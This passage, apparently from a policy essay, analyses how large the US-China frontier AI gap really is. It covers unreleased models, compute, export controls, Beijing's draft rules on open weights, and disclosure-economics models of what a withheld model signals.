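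Several outlets reported this story, but they seem to rely on the same few unnamed sources, so it counts as one piece of evidence. The story doesn't cover every company, and it leaves out any models the Chinese government or army may have ordered for their own use. The American government could have such models too.

### Two ways to read the record

Many American observers think public comparisons understate their country's lead. scaling01 argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because they were unsure what the government would let them release. On this view, K3 looked close to the frontier only because customers couldn't yet buy Fable 5.1 or GPT-6, and nobody would say China was catching up once those models went on sale.

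This was partly right. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, less than seven weeks after K3, so Anthropic may well have been near the end of training it in July. Its release restored the American public lead on the Progress Index, but Moonshot's K3.1 Pro drew level 52 days later. The lead lasted longer on Surge AI's harder coding tasks.

Skeptics reply that Americans often announce leads that nobody can check. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot launched K3, which rivaled the best American models on important benchmarks. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, and claiming a valuable but fragile lead supports the case for them.

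However, K3's launch is weak evidence against Amodei's estimate, because his estimate was about hacking and K3 did badly on the hacking tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran that month. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months overlaps with the lower part of Amodei's range, and a later article by Barry put open-weight models six to seven months behind on hacking. Amodei's upper figure of 12 months has less support.

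Experts who followed both sides were unsure too. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report in 2026 titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He thought K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Yet in July he told Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose new models prompted the article.

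A reasonable compromise is to count a hidden American lead only to the extent that it is supported by evidence outsiders can check. Mythos Preview counts because CAISI tested it and the public later got a similar model. OpenAI's mathematics model is evidence of a strong unreleased system, but it doesn't establish the length of any lead. GPT-6.1 Astra adds almost no evidence of a lead.

The table applies the formula to K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1, starting from the 52 days between their launches. The waiting times are assumptions, since neither company has said how long it waited.

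| Assumption | American wait | Chinese wait | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company waited | 0 days | 0 days | 52 days |
| Anthropic waited a month for government testing | 30 days | 0 days | 82 days |
| Anthropic waited as long as it did with Mythos | 105 days | 0 days | 157 days |
| Anthropic waited one month and Moonshot two | 30 days | 60 days | 22 days |

The true gap would be zero only if Moonshot waited 52 days longer than Anthropic to release its finished model. If Anthropic waited 30 days, Moonshot would need to have finished K3.1 Pro by August 2, only 17 days after it launched K3. That is unlikely, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 a good deal further. Another Chinese company could have had an equally good model by then, but there is no sign of one. The hidden leads therefore probably favor the United States, making the true gap on this index somewhat larger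 than the public one. The size of the difference is mostly guesswork, and an estimate of a year or more would need evidence that no American company has published.

### Why one model isn't a country's capability

Even a perfect measure of the true gap would compare only each country's best model. Two countries with equally good models can differ greatly in what they can do with them.

The most obvious difference is computing power. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A country with the same model but only enough chips for 1,000 agents would need 880 hours, or about 37 days, assuming the work divides evenly. That delay might not matter for a mathematics problem, but it would if both countries were trying to find and repair flaws in their power grids before an enemy exploited them. scaling01 makes a similar point about a conflict in which one side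 has a million of Nvidia's latest chips and the other has only older, slower ones. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Kimi and Xi* also raises the possibility that the ratio of computing power matters more than the gap between models.

Spending gives a rough idea of the imbalance. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The true ratio is probably smaller, since these figures leave out government money, which is important in China. If Chinese models are only a few months behind despite this difference, money alone probably doesn't decide the race, and Chinese companies are either very efficient or benefiting a lot from American work.

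Distillation may partly explain why K3 is close to the best American models. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that the gap is too narrow for distillation to be the whole explanation, and points to the talent and resources that China has put into AI. This is plausible, but we would also expect a narrow gap if distillation worked very well. An ability that a Chinese company showed before any American one did would be better evidence of domestic strength.

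The number of strong companies also matters, because a country that relies on one laboratory can lose its position if that laboratory fails or its best people leave. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and saw it as a sign of "growing depth", since more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. By late 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released models near the top of at least one ranking. The United States still leads in the number of notable models, 50 to 30, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's index.

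American depth is less impressive on some tests than that count suggests. On Surge AI's coding tasks, the top five models all came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 16.1%, slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Based on Google and Meta alone, the United States would have had no lead on this test, even though both are among the richest companies in the world.

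A country also needs to keep producing better models, and a new American rule could make that harder for China. Export controls had stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but not from renting them in other countries. The new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026).

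Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also faces delays, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to train on their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives an even bleaker account of the developers' prospects.

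In the earlier example, a starting lag of 2 months and a release every 6 months gave an average lag of 5 months. With a release every 12 months, the average would be 2 + 12/2 = 8 months, and the lag would reach 14 months just before each new model. The starting lag would probably grow too, since a company with less computing power would have trouble matching a frontier that had advanced for a year. Other Chinese companies could release models during some of the intervals, especially Alibaba, which has the most computing power of its own.

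These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies might exaggerate the damage to argue against the rule or play it down to reassure investors. Washington may also grant licenses, and some data centers may ignore the rule. But if Moonshot does depend on foreign data centers, K3.1 Pro's scores partly reflected computing power outside China. Anyone who downloaded the model in November would get the same scores from it a year later, even if Moonshot could no longer build a successor.

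## What it would mean if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best AI models. China's Commerce Ministry led the talks. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some that companies hadn't yet released. The options went as far as barring public release, The Wire China noted.

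Ten days later, in a speech in Shanghai that The Wire China also quotes, Xi Jinping spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open-source AI. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Tech Policy Press traces the wording about openness to a 2017 government plan and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

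Beijing has since proposed detailed export rules, and Alibaba has launched a flagship model without releasing its weights. Most Chinese developers still publish their weights, but foreign observers may soon have to decide what it means when a company or a country stops.

### What Beijing has proposed

Chinese legal scholars had been arguing for some time that the rules should depend on how sensitive a model is. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish core national-security technology. In August this was still a scholar's proposal, but the options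 officials discussed with companies were similar. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes them as simple licenses for lower-end models and much closer control of higher-end ones.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. For large models, the controls would cover the weights, as Stan (2026), in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*, reports. A later article, Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists three thresholds, any one of which seems to be enough:

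- more than 10²⁶ operations of training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability in the world's top ten

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. The training limit is probably harder to reach. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need about 160 trillion tokens of training to get there:

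10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rules would most likely cover a model of this kind because of its size or ranking.

The draft would not ban open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology already in the public domain, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and companies could still serve foreigners through apps and APIs. However, a new model isn't in the public domain until someone releases it. An interim rule already requires companies to register before exporting a listed technology. In late October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly.

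China's draft AI cyber export controls didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. The draft would restrict exports of AI that discovers software vulnerabilities, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a very capable hacking model, was also downloadable in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed could rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). This does not necessarily mark the start of a national retreat from open weights. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max and the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published the weights of its Max model in the 3.8 series. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the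 company in January, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max closed simply because the managers prevailed this time.

### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) independently explained why people should often assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Their argument applies when disclosure is free, buyers can check it, and everyone knows that the seller has something to disclose.

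Suppose that AI companies have models whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and that each company wants outsiders to rate its model as highly as possible. If no company published anything, outsiders would assume that each model was average, or 5. Every company with a model above 5 would then gain by publishing. Outsiders would know that the remaining models were between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so companies above 2.5 would publish too, which would lower the average of the rest to 1.25. This continues until only a company with a 0 has no reason to publish, and outsiders are right to treat silence as a 0.

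Publishing weights usually costs something, though. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose it is 2. The company that is just indifferent has quality t. It gets t − 2 if it publishes, and if it stays silent outsiders give it the average of everything from 0 to t:

t − 2 = t/2, so t = 4

Companies with models rated above 4 publish, and the rest don't. Outsiders value a silent company at 2, although its model could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Silence is still evidence of a weaker model, but it gives outsiders a much less precise idea of how weak the model is.

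Assuming a fixed cost of publishing may be wrong for AI, because a company with a better model usually has more sales to lose by giving it away. Suppose instead that a company loses 60% of its model's value by publishing. If no company publishes, outsiders value each model at 5. The company with the best model, worth 10, would get only 4 by publishing, so neither it nor any other company can gain by publishing first.

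| | Free disclosure | Fixed cost of 2 | Cost of 60% of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company with a 3 gets by publishing | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| What a company with an 8 gets by publishing | 8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| What a company with a 10 gets by publishing | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| What outsiders think a silent model is worth | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Who publishes | Everyone above 0 | Everyone above 4 | Nobody |

Another outcome is possible at 60%. If outsiders assumed that every silent company had a worthless model, all the others would publish, because 40% of something is better than nothing. But this outcome is fragile. If the companies below 1 stayed silent, silence would be worth 0.5, and every company below 1.25 would do better to stay silent too. That would raise the value of silence again, and so on.

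Small changes in cost can also have large effects. If the cost of publishing were 40% of quality instead of 60%, the best company would get 6 by publishing, which is better than 5, and the rest would follow one after another as in the free case. With these numbers, a rise in cost past 50% could take the whole industry from publishing everything to publishing nothing, without any model getting better or worse.

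Ronald Dye pointed out another problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Some people who say nothing have nothing to disclose yet, and outsiders can't tell them from people who are hiding bad news. Suppose publishing is free again, but half the companies are still training their next model, which outsiders expect to average 5. The companies hiding a finished model are those below some quality t. They make up t/20 of all companies and average t/2, so outsiders value a silent company at the average of the two groups:

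t = (0.5 × 5 + t/20 × t/2) / (0.5 + t/20), so t ≈ 4.1

If a company withholds a model below about 4.1, outsiders can't tell it from a company whose model isn't ready, so they value both at 4.1 instead of 0. Z.ai, for example, reportedly hadn't finished training GLM-5.5 in November. Without that report, outsiders might have taken the missed release as a sign that the model was bad.

### American silence and Chinese silence

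OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models, so their keeping the weights private is almost no evidence of how good those models are. The better the model, the more they would lose by publishing it, so their situation is closer to the example with the 60% cost than to the one with free disclosure.

Security gives them another reason to withhold weights, one that also becomes stronger as models improve. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that a developer can't watch for dangerous uses of a model that other people run on their own hardware, and that closed companies therefore spend heavily to prevent theft of their weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter in favor of open models, concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them.

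American companies also reveal some of what their models can do. Outsiders can test GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, through OpenAI's service. Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning is more useful for models that nobody outside the company can use, but even there Dye's objection applies, because an unreleased model may be unfinished.

A Chinese start-up that has always published its weights is different, because it accepted the drawbacks of doing so before. If it stops, either those drawbacks have grown or its models have become less impressive. The drawbacks might have grown because its model is better. Moonshot's founder argued in 2024 that giving away a leading model would be irrational, and if he returned to that view, Moonshot would stop releasing weights when its models were strongest.

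Closing could also make it harder for a Chinese company to sell in the United States. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the company has to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API". American companies don't have this problem, at least at home. So a Chinese start-up that gives up open weights probably has a substantial reason, but we can't tell from the decision alone whether that reason is good or bad news about its models.

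### Four explanations for a closed model

If Moonshot launched Kimi K4 in 2027 without releasing the weights, outsiders could still learn a lot from what else the company and its competitors did.

| Explanation | What would favor it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is disappointing | The hosted version does badly on held-out tests, or there is no hosted version | Outsiders get results as good as Moonshot's |
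| Moonshot can earn more by selling access | It promotes the service abroad and keeps publishing smaller or older models | It also turns away paying foreign customers |
| The government ordered it | Several companies stop at once, or publish only models just under an official limit | A competitor publishes a similar model under the same rules |
| The model is dangerous | Moonshot publishes a version without the dangerous skills, or restricts the hosted version as well | It publishes other models that are just as dangerous |

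Weakness is the easiest explanation to test, provided that foreigners can still use the model through a service. If Moonshot offered no service either, it would be more plausible that the model was weak, but also that it was dangerous or that the government had ordered Moonshot to withhold it.

The best evidence of a government order would be several developers closing their models at the same time. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of closing its models in a given quarter for its own reasons, and the decisions were independent, all four would close in the same quarter about once in 10,000 quarters. A common cause would be far more likely, but it wouldn't have to be Beijing. A chip shortage could push every developer toward selling access, and so could investors preparing for several stock-market listings.

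A Chinese government order to stop releasing weights might also show in how companies treat customers inside China. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the military want weights they can run offline on confidential data. If a company gave weights to those customers but refused foreign customers, an order would explain this better than weakness or the value of API sales.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights because of danger, it would be hard to tell this apart from a government order, since danger is the most likely reason for an order. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) reads the July talks as Beijing's attempt to get the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington already had over tools like Anthropic's Mythos. Tech Policy Press doubts that hacking ability alone would trigger a clampdown. It argues that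 attackers also need skill and computing power, and that China can prepare for new dangers while it is behind because American developers will probably meet them first.

An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a related reason for the government's tolerance. Few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the one actor that clearly can, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for now, but it would fail if a Chinese company took the lead, because a release would then give the United States something it didn't have. On this reasoning, Beijing should be most willing to stop releases when Chinese models are ahead, even though some observers might read the halt as a sign of weakness.

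The commercial explanation looks best for Qwen4-Max, since Alibaba can sell access through its own cloud business. Tech Policy Press gave the same explanation for the closed Qwen 3.6 model. A general government ban looks like a poor explanation, because Moonshot had published a 2.8-trillion-parameter model less than two weeks earlier. Regulators could have objected to Qwen4-Max in particular, and outsiders may have no way to find out. But customers can check Alibaba's claims about the model's performance.

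### When governments want rivals to know

Governments have motives that companies lack. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Green and Austin Long, examines why states reveal or hide secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability can deter a rival or strengthen a state's position in negotiations, but it may also teach the rival how to defeat that capability. Green and Long argue that the decision to reveal a capability depends mainly on how easily the state could replace it and how well the rival could respond once it knew.

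One of their cases is American submarine hunting during the Cold War. Soviet leaders who learned that the United States could find their missile submarines might become more cautious, but if they learned how it did so, they could make the submarines harder to find.

A general-purpose language model is fairly safe to reveal by this standard. A better one usually replaces it within months, and a rival can't stop it from writing good code. An unknown flaw in another country's power grid is much riskier to reveal, because the owner can repair it in a day and make the secret worthless. A government following Green and Long's reasoning would let companies publish coding models but keep secret the flaws it had used them to find. Outsiders would then see a lot of China's commercial capability and very little of its military capability, even if the government had no wish to mislead anyone about commercial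 models.

Releasing a model's weights also gives rivals a model they can use and improve, whereas a military parade only shows them that a missile exists. Beijing therefore has to consider how useful the model is to others as well as the impression it makes.

The United States can't make a published Chinese model worse, but it can make the next one harder to build, which gives Beijing some reason to look weak. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that states exaggerate their aims when they hope to win concessions, and play them down when a worried rival could protect itself in ways that hurt them. The paper is about intentions, not technical ability, but the second situation resembles China's position on chips. A model like K3 impresses customers and also strengthens the argument in Washington for tighter controls.

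China also has reasons to look strong. Beijing has promoted open models to poorer countries, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* suggests that restrictions could undermine that effort. Chinese chipmakers also benefit when they can adapt their products to published models. It isn't clear which of these considerations matters most to Chinese leaders, and ministries may disagree.

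### Hiding strength is easier than faking it

A government that decides what companies may publish can influence a rival's estimate of its country's AI capability without lying. Suppose three Chinese companies have models that would score 60, 70 and 85 on a foreign laboratory's private test, and regulators block the release of the best one. Foreigners who test the other two will correctly conclude that China can reach at least 70, and will be wrong only if they assume it can't do better.

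The regulators have no equally simple way to make China appear to have a model that scores 95. They would have to publish weights that earned that score on questions written by foreigners, which would require a model that capable. If the model owed much of its ability to American chips or the outputs of American models, its score could exaggerate China's independence but would still reflect the model's actual ability.

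A government can boast of a secret model that doesn't exist or deny having one that does, so its statements can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate its capability. With released weights, the main risk is underestimation, because the developer may have kept a better model for itself. Liang's assurance that DeepSeek won't do this would be very useful if outsiders could check it.

The draft export rules could lead foreigners to underestimate China's capability even if nobody intended that. One of the thresholds is a place in the world's top ten. If officials blocked every model that met it, Chinese companies could release weights only for models ranked eleventh or lower. The best Chinese open-weight model would always look somewhat behind, whether China's best model actually ranked tenth or first. As other countries' models improved, older Chinese flagships would drop out of the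 top ten and become eligible for release, so foreigners would see a steady series of good but outdated models.

There is no sign that officials intend to apply the rules this strictly, and the simplified licensing for open-source exports suggests that they don't. Foreign analysts could also correct for a limit they knew about. If several companies published models of 1.9 trillion parameters, for instance, analysts could reasonably guess that those companies had larger ones. Analysts would find it much harder to correct for a limit that officials passed on privately.

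The effect on foreign estimates would also depend on whether hosted access continued. *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a summary in OODA Loop, describes a July proposal to stop foreigners from downloading weights while still letting them use the models as a service. The October draft also wouldn't restrict services, although running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export and need a license. Under such rules, foreigners would have about as much evidence on new Chinese models as they now have on GPT or Claude. They could no longer repeat tests on an unchanging copy, but they could still compare the two countries' public models, and the hidden lead in the gap formula wouldn't grow just because the weights were closed.

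If Beijing also cut off foreign access to the services, the Chinese hidden lead could become large and very hard to measure, unless a Chinese testing body began to publish results for unreleased models. Foreign analysts would still have the K3.1 Pro weights as evidence of the minimum China could do in November 2026. A year later, they couldn't tell from those weights whether Chinese developers had fallen behind or were keeping much better models inside China.
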